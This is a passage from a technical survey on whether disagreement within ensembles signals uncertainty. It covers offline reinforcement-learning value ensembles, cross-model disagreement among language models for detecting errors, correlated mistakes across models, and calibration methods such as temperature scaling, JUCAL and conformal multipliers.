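Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions, with no chance to try new ones. A value network Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward after action a in state s. It learns partly from its own predictions. If an action earned reward r and led to state s′, the training target is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The policy prefers actions with high predicted values, so it seeks out actions that the network overrates, and nothing in the record corrects the mistake. Many methods therefore train an ensemble of value networks and trust only a cautious estimate, such as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

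*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) identifies a flaw in most of these methods, which give every member the same target, computed from the cautious estimate at the next state. A shared target discards the differences between members' predictions for that state, and this happens at every step. If each member's target instead uses that member's own prediction, differences about the distant future carry back through successive targets and accumulate in the ensemble's spread.

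For very wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the penalty that results from each method. Let d_j be a member's random difference from the others at recorded step j, and let w_j be the weight with which that step affects the value in question. Then

penalty with separate targets = SD(Σ_j w_j d_j)

penalty with a shared target = Σ_j w_j SD(d_j)

With a shared target, the penalty can be negative because some of the weights on the standard deviations can be negative. Suppose two steps have weights 1 and −0.8, and the differences at those steps are unrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Separate targets give a penalty of 1.89, while a shared target gives 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the estimate, which makes the method optimistic about an uncertain action. This happened at least once in 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems.

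In a benchmark where a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze, an ensemble of 64 networks with separate targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 on two datasets, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely, although their code differed by only two lines. All these ensembles were ordinary, so the training procedure alone determined whether their disagreement was a usable warning.

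The size of the spread was still arbitrary. Depending on the task, the best results came from subtracting four or eight standard deviations. If the spread were calibrated, the true value would almost never lie that far below the mean. The method also needed a separate penalty on unfamiliar actions when the recorded data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, because the members had no examples of what bad actions lead to.

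An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, used the worst-member rule, which takes the ensemble's lowest prediction. For normally distributed predictions, their formula puts the expected minimum about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean with 10 members, 2.3 with 50 and 3.0 with 500. Adding members therefore strengthens the penalty, even though the rule has no explicit penalty weight. On some tasks their method needed up to 500 networks.

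They traced this to members whose predictions change in the same way as the action changes. Suppose an action consists of throttle and steering, and two members both predict 10 for a recorded action. Both add one point for each unit of throttle. For each unit of steering, one adds 0.2 and the other subtracts 0.2. If the policy adds two units of throttle, both members predict 12, and the spread is zero even if the record contains nothing like that action. Two units of steering would give 10.4 and 9.6. The policy can therefore increase the throttle without any penalty.

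EDAC adds a term to the loss that penalises members for having similar slopes at recorded actions. On a set of simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 85.2 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's. Using more networks without this term averaged 84.5, and the best earlier method averaged 73.7. On the tasks that had required 200 to 500 networks, EDAC needed fewer than 50.

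These results show that low spread in an ordinary ensemble does not guarantee that the members' predictions are accurate. EDAC's larger spread does not measure uncertainty either, because the designer sets the strength of the extra term, as with the diversity penalties for classifiers, and the term pushes the slopes apart whether or not the data determine the true slope. The spread is still useful as a penalty for leaving the recorded data, but its scale comes from tuning.

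EDAC also gives all its members a shared target. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared worst-member target matched separate targets on similar walking and running tasks when the ensemble had four networks, but did worse on 7 of 12 datasets when it had 64. The shared target also failed in the mazes. This flaw evidently doesn't cause failure on every task, and differences in tuning may explain why An and colleagues did well with much larger ensembles.

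### Adversarial inputs

Researchers have also proposed diverse ensembles as a defence against adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They reasoned that a change that misleads one member is less likely to mislead others that rely on different features, and early tests reported large gains. Later, stronger tests that targeted the whole ensemble found much less protection. Members that are diverse on ordinary inputs can still share errors that a thorough search will find, so their agreement on an adversarial input is weak evidence that the answer is right.

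## What does disagreement between different language models show?

Language models from different developers form a diverse ensemble that nobody had to design, because their architectures, training data and fine-tuning differ. Anyone who can query the models can compare their answers, and researchers hope that doing so will expose errors that a single model repeats every time. Researchers first need a way to compare answers by meaning, because two models can say the same thing in different words.

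### Scoring disagreement in free text

A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Self-consistency, a common measure of confidence, is how well several sampled answers agree. This measure fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, also compare a model's answers with those of other models:

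1. They sample several answers from the model under test and from each of the others.
2. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same.
3. Self-similarity is the average similarity among the model's own answers. Cross-similarity is the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers.
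4. Disagreement is self-similarity minus cross-similarity.

Without the subtraction, a model whose own answers vary would seem to disagree with the others even if all the models behaved alike. Hamidieh and colleagues treat 1 minus self-similarity as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Self-similarity cancels when they add the two, so the total is 1 minus cross-similarity. The table shows three cases in which similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

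| Model under test | Other models | Self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Half always A, half always B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or B equally often | A or B equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | Always A | 0.52 | 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.4 |

The score can be negative, as in the last row, when the other models concentrate their probability more than the model under test does. But if each of M models is tested in turn against the others, the average of their scores is the variance of their probabilities, summed over the possible answers and calculated with divisor M − 1. The method therefore applies a familiar score to meanings instead of labels.

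*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with Jensen-Shannon disagreement. It sorts all the models' answers into shared clusters, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so every model has a probability for each cluster. Its score, Collaborative Entropy, adds this disagreement to the models' average entropy. With equal weights, the sum is the entropy of the average prediction, which often beat disagreement alone in earlier sections.

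On 200 trivia questions, Collaborative Entropy for two models had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.666 for average member entropy and 0.661 for disagreement. Adding a third model raised these to 0.772, 0.673 and 0.716. It also lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 37.5%, so Collaborative Entropy's larger advantage can't be credited to diversity alone. When the system withheld its least certain answers, Collaborative Entropy did no better than average member entropy.

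The score is zero when every model is certain of the same meaning. Sun and colleagues call this the ideal state, but the score is also zero when every model is certain of the same wrong answer.

### Catching confident errors

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They gave the models 100 prompts for each of ten tasks, which covered question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarisation. A larger language model judged whether the answers were correct.

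They first pooled all the tasks and took the 5% of answers on which the model under test was most consistent with itself. Among these, the wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than the correct ones. Cross-model disagreement separated correct answers from wrong ones less well when a model's own answers varied more.

Sampling one model more times did not have the same effect. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from Gemma gave an AUROC of 0.71, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.84. For Llama, the figures were 0.81 and 0.89. Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other developers' models with noisy copies of the model under test, which helped less. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer will keep giving it, and its near-copies are likely to do the same.

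The next table gives AUROC for detecting errors on six of the tasks, averaged over the five models. Self-inconsistency is 1 minus self-similarity.

| Task | Self-inconsistency | Disagreement | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several documents | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA: questions in a conversation | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA: trivia | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
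| GSM8K: school mathematics | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |
| XSum: short summaries | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |

Adding disagreement helped on every task on average, by 0.15 on HotpotQA. On its own, however, disagreement was close to chance on several tasks.

### When the models have different strengths

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for properties of a task that would explain when disagreement alone works. They examined overlap, which is the number of questions two models both answered correctly divided by the number at least one of them did. They also examined complementarity, which is how much accuracy would improve over the best single model if a correct answer were chosen whenever any model gave one. Across tasks, the AUROC of disagreement rose with overlap (r = +0.72) and fell with complementarity (r = −0.72).

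Disagreement is a better warning of error when the models know the same things, although designers usually want the members of an ensemble to complement each other. Models with the same knowledge give similar answers when they are right and different ones when they guess. Specialists, however, disagree even when one of them is right. Suppose five models answer a question about medieval law and only one knows the subject. The other four guess, so the expert's correct answer gets a high disagreement score.

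XSum is an example of the first situation. Qwen's summaries passed the judge's test 48% of the time, while the other models' summaries passed only 12% to 20% of the time. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.31 for Qwen, so its good summaries typically drew more disagreement than its bad ones. Llama's AUROC was 0.37. A text also has many acceptable summaries, so two models can differ without either being wrong. Adding disagreement still improved the scores on XSum on average, because it helped the other models a lot, but it made the scores for Qwen and Llama slightly worse. On HotpotQA the models were closer in accuracy, at 58% to 71%, and disagreement had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.68 for each.

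On GSM8K, adding disagreement also lowered the AUROC for the best model, Llama, from 0.727 to 0.626. Llama solved 69% of the problems, more than any of the others. Comparing a strong model with weaker ones can therefore make the score worse, but it doesn't always. On TriviaQA, the four small models from other developers improved the score even for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions for choosing the models:

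- The models should cover different but plausible ways of answering.
- They should not be near-copies of one another.
- Each model's weight should reflect how credible it is, so equal weights are appropriate only if the models are about equally good.

The study used models of similar size from different developers and weighted them equally to try to meet these conditions. The third condition clearly failed on XSum, where the best model was right four times as often as the worst. It is also hard to check in advance, since the same five models were nearly equal in accuracy on CoQA.

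The correlations are weak evidence for the explanation because they compare whole tasks, and there were at most ten. Nine tasks would be consistent with the reported p-value of 0.03, and with nine, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.1 to 0.94.

Overlap also depends heavily on accuracy. If two models make independent errors, their overlap is 0.90 when each answers 95% of questions correctly and 0.11 when each answers 20% correctly. Complementarity has to be small when the best model is right 97% of the time. Both correlations may therefore show mainly that disagreement works better on easy tasks. The two easiest, CoQA and translation, had the highest overlap and some of the best results, but each model made only three to nine errors on them. A better test would keep the questions fixed and vary the models in the ensemble.

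### Mixed teams and uniform teams

In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) compared two teams of language models on the same questions. Each team had five agents, and each agent was a model given different instructions, such as to reason analytically or to act as a devil's advocate. The uniform team used Qwen3.5-27B for all five agents. The mixed team used it for three and the smaller, older Llama-3.1-8B for two. The table shows how often the agents disagreed, and how well the number of votes for the majority answer predicted whether that answer was right.

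| | StrategyQA, uniform | StrategyQA, mixed | TruthfulQA, uniform | TruthfulQA, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 53.0% | 45.6% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| AUROC of the vote count | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.798 | 0.881 |

The mixed team disagreed less often, but its disagreement predicted errors better on TruthfulQA. The improvement on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, was within the margin of error. Choosing different models on purpose can therefore lower disagreement scores and still improve how well they rank questions by risk of error.

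Jiang suggests that the weaker Llama model tends to go along with the majority. Another explanation is that the uniform team's disagreement was partly artificial. If the agents' numbers follow the order in which the paper lists their roles, Llama took over the role of devil's advocate, which was told to look for reasons the obvious answer might be wrong. A smaller model may follow such instructions less closely, which would remove some disagreement unrelated to error. The experiment changed developer, size and ability together, so it is unclear which mattered.

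Jiang's main proposal is to look at the content of the disagreement as well as the vote. A language model reads the agents' reasoning and rates, for example, how much evidence the two sides share and how strong the minority's argument is. For the uniform team, a classifier trained on these ratings raised average AUROC over four sets of questions from 0.770 to 0.802. With the mixed team, the classifier's AUROC was 0.904 on TruthfulQA but 0.687 on StrategyQA, lower than the 0.706 it reached on StrategyQA with the uniform team.

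*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely one model's answer is under a second model. This detected errors better than measures based on one model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the AUROC had no clear relation to the difference in ability between the two models (correlation 0.11, p = 0.72). The paper infers that architectural diversity is what matters. A null result from such a small sample cannot establish that, but it does suggest that the second model need not be stronger.

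Some disagreement between models doesn't come from differences in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they should if the questions depend on the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it came mostly from one very small model.

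Diverse models also differ in how confident they usually are. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images. Each ensemble kept the answer given with the highest confidence by any of its models, and the study did not measure disagreement. It tested 34 confidence measures on 24 ensembles and 20 datasets.

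The best measure for a given ensemble and dataset usually beat the best single model, but a poorly chosen one could do much worse. On a set of university-level questions, a Qwen model scored 72.3% by itself and a GLM model 62.5%. Choosing between their answers by each model's confidence in its first token (a word or part of a word) gave only 65.0%. Evidently GLM was often more confident than Qwen when GLM was wrong. An ensemble of three runs of one model avoids this problem because the runs' confidences are on the same scale, and Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with such an ensemble. The same differences in scale between models will affect any disagreement score that uses their probabilities.

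### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong but give different answers, their disagreement is still a warning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how often two models are both wrong and how often their wrong answers match.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42.3% on the second. If wrong answers were random, the figures would be 33% and 12.7%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on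 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

The random baseline probably makes models look more closely related than they are. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would often choose the same ones. Whatever the cause, though, a user can't detect an error from disagreement when the models all give the same wrong answer.

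Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

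Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.26, that joint rate falls to 8.2%. But if the less correlated models each accepted 23% of false claims, the joint rate would be 9.9%. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of less correlated errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the shared rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The shared rate ranged from 0.5% to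 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members came from different families.

Some shared errors can be proven without knowing the right answers. The test is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could prove that at least 11% were. The test misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

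### Wrong consensus within one model

Repeated samples from one model are even more likely to share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the largest version's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The mid-sized version was about as accurate overall, but it reached 80% agreement less often, and its agreed answer was then wrong 36% of the time.

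Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to investigate where this agreement comes from. For each question, they estimated how strongly the model preferred each wrong answer, using only the other runs, and then simulated independent samples with those preferences. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong GPQA runs, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where the model has to produce a number instead of choosing an option. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. The samples were collected differently for GPT-4.1 and the open models, so this difference may not come from the models themselves.

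More samples do not expose the error because the model's preference is stable. Fifty samples can estimate that preference precisely, but they can't show whether it is right. This is also why a panel of samples from one model can be better calibrated than a panel of different models and still be less accurate, as *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports.

Agreement among different models is some evidence that their answer is right. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered radiology questions, and they agreed more strongly when the majority was right than when it was wrong. Wrong majorities typically included only 56% of the models, but on a few questions a large majority chose a wrong answer.

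### Are more capable models more alike?

Results from Kim and colleagues in 2025 suggest that pairs of more accurate language models are more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after allowing for shared developers. On the smaller of two leaderboards, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, compared with 5 for higher accuracy.

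Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon disagreement can't settle the question, because two accurate models will have low scores simply by both being right. Goel and colleagues' measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

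Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one according to its probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. With four options, two models that are 90% accurate would agree 81.3% of the time by chance, so agreeing on 85% of questions gives a similarity of only 0.20. Two models that are 50% accurate would agree 33.3% of the time by chance, so agreeing on half the questions gives 0.25. On this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

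Part of this trend may come from the test's questions and answer key rather than from the models. Capable models get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss may be those with the most tempting wrong options. Even unrelated models would tend to choose the same tempting option, but Goel and colleagues' formula, like the random baseline, assumes that they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

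More recent tests show that stronger models still fail on some of the same questions, but they don't show whether this shared failure is still growing. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Every model also failed on the same 12.7% of GPQA Diamond questions presented without answer options.

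Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. If three models are each wrong on half the questions and no two of them have correlated errors, the share of questions that all three get wrong could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. But Chen's figures include any wrong answer, whether or not the models gave the same one, so disagreement could still have given a warning on questions where their wrong answers differed.

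Chen also found only a small benefit from using different developers. Among 15 of the models, the average error correlation on a mix of tests was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On a harder one, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Ding's data tentatively suggest the opposite. In a small comparison, the two smaller Claude models gave the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance, but the largest, Claude Opus 4.7, did not. A stronger model makes fewer errors to compare, so the lack of a clear match is weak evidence that its errors are different.

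## Can disagreement scores be recalibrated for a diverse ensemble?

Some of the disagreement between different models only reflects differences in how confident each one usually is. A small set of labelled examples is enough to measure these differences and remove most of their effect. Labelled examples can also correct the size of disagreement scores, and sometimes their ranking, but they cannot enable the scores to detect errors that all members share.

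### Putting members on the same confidence scale

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to give the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out labelled data. In a diverse ensemble, each member can have its own temperature. If one member is just a less confident copy of another, the fitted temperatures cancel the difference and the two stop disagreeing.

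This changes the members' probabilities as well as the final score, so it can change the ranking of inputs. Suppose member A is overconfident and needs a temperature of 3.3, while member B needs no correction.

| Input | A and B before scaling | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | A and B after scaling | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 |
| Second | 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.032 | 0.56 and 0.45 | 0.006 |

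Before scaling, the first input has the higher score, although the members differ there only in their usual confidence. Scaling moves the higher score to the second input, where the members choose different labels. But a single temperature corrects a member's confidence only on average. If a member is over-confident only about blurred images, most of that over-confidence remains.

Calibrating each member does not calibrate the ensemble. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and two calibrated members rely on independent evidence. If each gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, each piece of evidence favours "yes" by 4 to 1. Together they favour it by 16 to 1, so the right probability is 0.94, but the members' average is still 0.8.

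Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared separate temperatures for each network with a single shared one, chosen to minimise the loss of the ensemble's average prediction. With four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the data held out, the ensemble's expected calibration error was 0.009 without scaling, 0.013 with separate temperatures and 0.005 with a shared one. Separate temperatures improved the calibration of the individual networks but worsened the ensemble's. The shared temperature also helped on tabular and text data, but sometimes harmed an ensemble of small graph networks.

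The members of each ensemble had the same architecture, so their usual confidence probably differed little. In a diverse ensemble, designers could fit a temperature for each member, then multiply all the temperatures by one factor chosen for the average. Fredsgaard and Schmidt did not test this combination.

Calibrating the ensemble's average does not determine how large the disagreement should be. In the example with independent evidence, both members output 0.8, and halving their temperatures raises each output to the correct value, 0.94. If the members instead output 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperatures leaves their average at the correct value, 0.5, but raises their Jensen-Shannon disagreement from 0.19 to 0.47 nats.

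Holding out between 1% and 5% of the data to fit the temperatures usually worked best. With only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 data, about 50 images, the fitted temperatures were unstable. Holding out 20% left less data for training and raised the ensemble's error rate from about 4.1% to 4.7%.

### Adjusting disagreement and member uncertainty separately

An ensemble can be under-confident on familiar inputs and over-confident on unfamiliar ones. Raising its temperature helps with the unfamiliar inputs but makes the familiar ones worse. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, therefore use two constants, one mainly for the members' own uncertainty and one mainly for their disagreement:

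1. Divide every member's raw outputs by c₁, as in ordinary temperature scaling.
2. For each input, average the scaled outputs over the members.
3. Multiply each member's distance from that average by c₂.
4. Convert the results to probabilities and average them.
5. Repeat for a grid of values of c₁ and c₂, and keep the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out data. Then search a finer grid around that pair.

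If f_m is member m's list of raw outputs and f̄ is the members' average, the final prediction is

(1/M) Σ_m softmax([f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁)

Setting c₂ to 1 gives the shared temperature that Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested, and setting it to 0 makes all members identical. The table shows the effect of c₂ on the three lesion models, with c₁ fixed at 1.

| c₂ | Members' probabilities | Average prediction | Average member entropy (nats) | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
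|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.72, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.572 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.384 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.98, 0.91, 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.148 | 0.510 |

Changing c₂ also changes the average member entropy, and Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that no method can adjust one kind of uncertainty completely separately from the other. But the average prediction hardly changes, and the loss that JUCAL minimises depends only on this average, so an image like this one provides almost no information about the right value of c₂.

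The fit has to rely on other inputs. If two members give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80, raising c₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.72. In a diverse ensemble, such a gap may exist only because one member is usually more confident than the other, which the shared c₁ cannot correct. Fitting a separate temperature for each member before applying JUCAL therefore seems sensible, though the paper does not test this.

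The main experiments used ensembles of 5 and 50 text classifiers. A search program selected the members from a pool of fine-tuned GPT2, BERT, BART, ALBERT and T5 models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. Each of the six classification tasks had a full training set and a version a tenth of the size. JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15%. It also reduced the number of labels a prediction needed to include the right one with high probability, usually 99%, by up to 20%. On most datasets, five members with JUCAL did better than 50 members with a single temperature applied to their average.

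JUCAL also improved AUROC on every dataset, reducing the distance from a perfect score by up to 40%. A temperature applied after averaging did not change AUROC, but a shared temperature applied before averaging also improved it on every dataset, so JUCAL's improvement cannot come entirely from c₂. These AUROC figures measure how well the predicted probabilities separated the classes, not how well disagreement identified errors.

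One check did examine disagreement itself, by comparing calibrated ensembles of 50 members trained on the full data with ones trained on a tenth of it. Jensen-Shannon disagreement was lower with the full data on all six tasks, while average member entropy showed no consistent decline. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but the check does not establish that the score has the right size or ranks individual inputs correctly. Heiss and colleagues also did not compare mixed ensembles with ordinary ones.

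JUCAL multiplies the spread of the members' raw outputs by c₂/c₁ on every input. A large c₂ therefore works well when disagreement is already concentrated on unfamiliar inputs. If different architectures disagree about familiar inputs for harmless reasons, JUCAL amplifies that disagreement too.

### Fitting a multiplier to one ensemble

A multiplier estimated for an ordinary ensemble can be badly wrong for a diverse one, so each ensemble needs its own. Conformal prediction is a standard way to fit it. For 90% intervals around a numerical prediction, the steps are:

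1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, for example 99 of them.
2. For each case, divide the absolute error of the average prediction by the members' standard deviation.
3. Sort the 99 ratios and take the 90th smallest, q.
4. For a new case, use the interval from the average minus q standard deviations to the average plus q standard deviations.

If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 others, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however the designers made the members. Designers can set an alarm for unfamiliar inputs using only the scores of 99 familiar ones. If the threshold is the 95th smallest score, another familiar input will score above it at most 5% of the time. Neither the interval nor the alarm requires disagreement to be a particular size beforehand.

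Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a similar multiplier on a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Five members predict the robot's next state, and the simulator feeds their average back in to predict the following one, so errors build up over a long forecast. In the published simulator, the members share most of their network, called the trunk, and only the final layers are separate. Their disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it was far too small as an estimate of their size.

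Singh then trained new ensembles to find out how much the shared trunk mattered. The table gives the results for forecasts of 100 steps.

| Measure | Shared trunk | Independently trained members | Value for calibrated normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error divided by average standard deviation | 10.5 | 5.2 | 0.80 |
| Outcomes within one standard deviation | 8.19% | 15.31% | 68.27% |

Training the members independently halved the ensemble's over-confidence but left it severely over-confident. About 71% of the improvement came from a larger spread and the rest from smaller errors. These figures rest on only four forecasts, though a repeat with 20 forecasts found a similar 1.8-fold improvement. The independent members shared the same architecture, so this was still an ordinary ensemble.

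For the published simulator, Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length on nine recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth. The next table shows how many outcomes fell within one standard deviation with these multipliers and with a single multiplier that suited one-step forecasts.

| Forecast length | No multiplier | Single multiplier | Multiplier for each length |
|---|---|---|---|
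| 1 step | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 100 steps | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% |
| 368 steps | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% |

The multiplier had to grow from about 6.6 for one step to 42 for 368 steps, so no single value could work. Even with the right multipliers, intervals of two standard deviations at 100 steps covered only 83.5% of outcomes instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The natural remedy would be to fit a separate conformal threshold for the wider interval.

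No record exists of the published simulator's training data, so it may have trained on the same ten episodes. When Singh trained new shared-trunk ensembles and tested them on unseen episodes, the multipliers met the standard for calibration in only 72 of 180 checks. Coverage over all the episodes combined was still 67% at 100 steps, so intervals that were too wide in some cases evidently offset ones that were too narrow in others.

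The multipliers also did not transfer between the published simulator and Singh's own ensembles, although both had the same architecture. Applying one model's multipliers to the other clearly changed coverage by more than ten percentage points in 52 of 72 comparisons. Retraining an ensemble can therefore make its old multipliers unreliable, and changing its members' design probably can too. Singh did not fit multipliers to the independently trained members.

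### When the ranking is wrong

A strictly increasing rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change their AUROC. A single rescaling of this kind can repair a level failure, where the scores have the wrong magnitude, but not a ranking failure, where they are in the wrong order.

In the earlier house-price example, the diverse ensemble had more spread for the farmhouse but a much larger error for the damp flat. Suppose the two kinds of property are equally common, errors are normally distributed, and each spread equals its expected value. Conformal 90% intervals would then extend about 4.7 either side of the prediction for a farmhouse and 3.7 for a damp flat. They would contain the true price of almost every farmhouse but only 80% of the flats. Average coverage would be 90%, as intended, but the flats would have narrower intervals despite their larger errors.

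Separate multipliers for farmhouses and flats would correct both the size and the order of the scores, much as Singh's multipliers did for different forecast lengths. The designer would need to know the relevant groups in advance and have labelled cases from each.

Another option is to split the spread by its source. If a diverse ensemble contains several members of each type, such as two seeds of each architecture, its variance has two parts:

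total variance = average variance within each type + variance of the types' averages

Suppose two architectures with two seeds each predict the prices of two houses.

| House | Architecture A | Architecture B | Total variance | Within types | Between types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 and 9 | 11 and 13 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 7 and 11 | 9 and 13 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ensemble produces the same four predictions for each house, so any ordinary disagreement score is the same for both. But the predictions for the first house clearly differ between architectures, while most of the variation for the second comes from the random seed.

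Some of the between-type variance also comes from seeds, because an average of two seeds is noisy. We can correct for this by estimating the seed variance from each pair with divisor 1, which gives 2 for the first house and 8 for the second. An average of two seeds has half that variance, so 1 and 4. The variance of the two architecture averages, again with divisor 1, is 8 for the first house and 2 for the second. Subtracting the seed noise leaves 7 and −2. The negative estimate means seed noise alone could explain the difference between the architectures' averages for the second house.

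Jensen-Shannon disagreement splits in the same way when each type has the same number of members. The between-type part is the entropy of the overall average minus the average entropy of the types' own averages, and the within-type part is the rest.

A designer can then fit a separate weight for each part:

predicted squared error = a + w × within-type variance + b × between-type variance

Two weights can change how the inputs are ranked, which a single multiplier can't do. If architectures often disagree where the ensemble is right, as they did about the farmhouse, the fit should give b a low value. The seed variance was 1 for the farmhouse and 2 for the damp flat, so a score based mostly on the within-type part would rank them correctly. If architectures often disagree where the ensemble is wrong but members that differ only by seed agree, b should be high.

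None of the experiments described so far tested this kind of score. Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning runs for each of five pretraining runs, which is the structure the score needs.

### Shared errors and changed conditions

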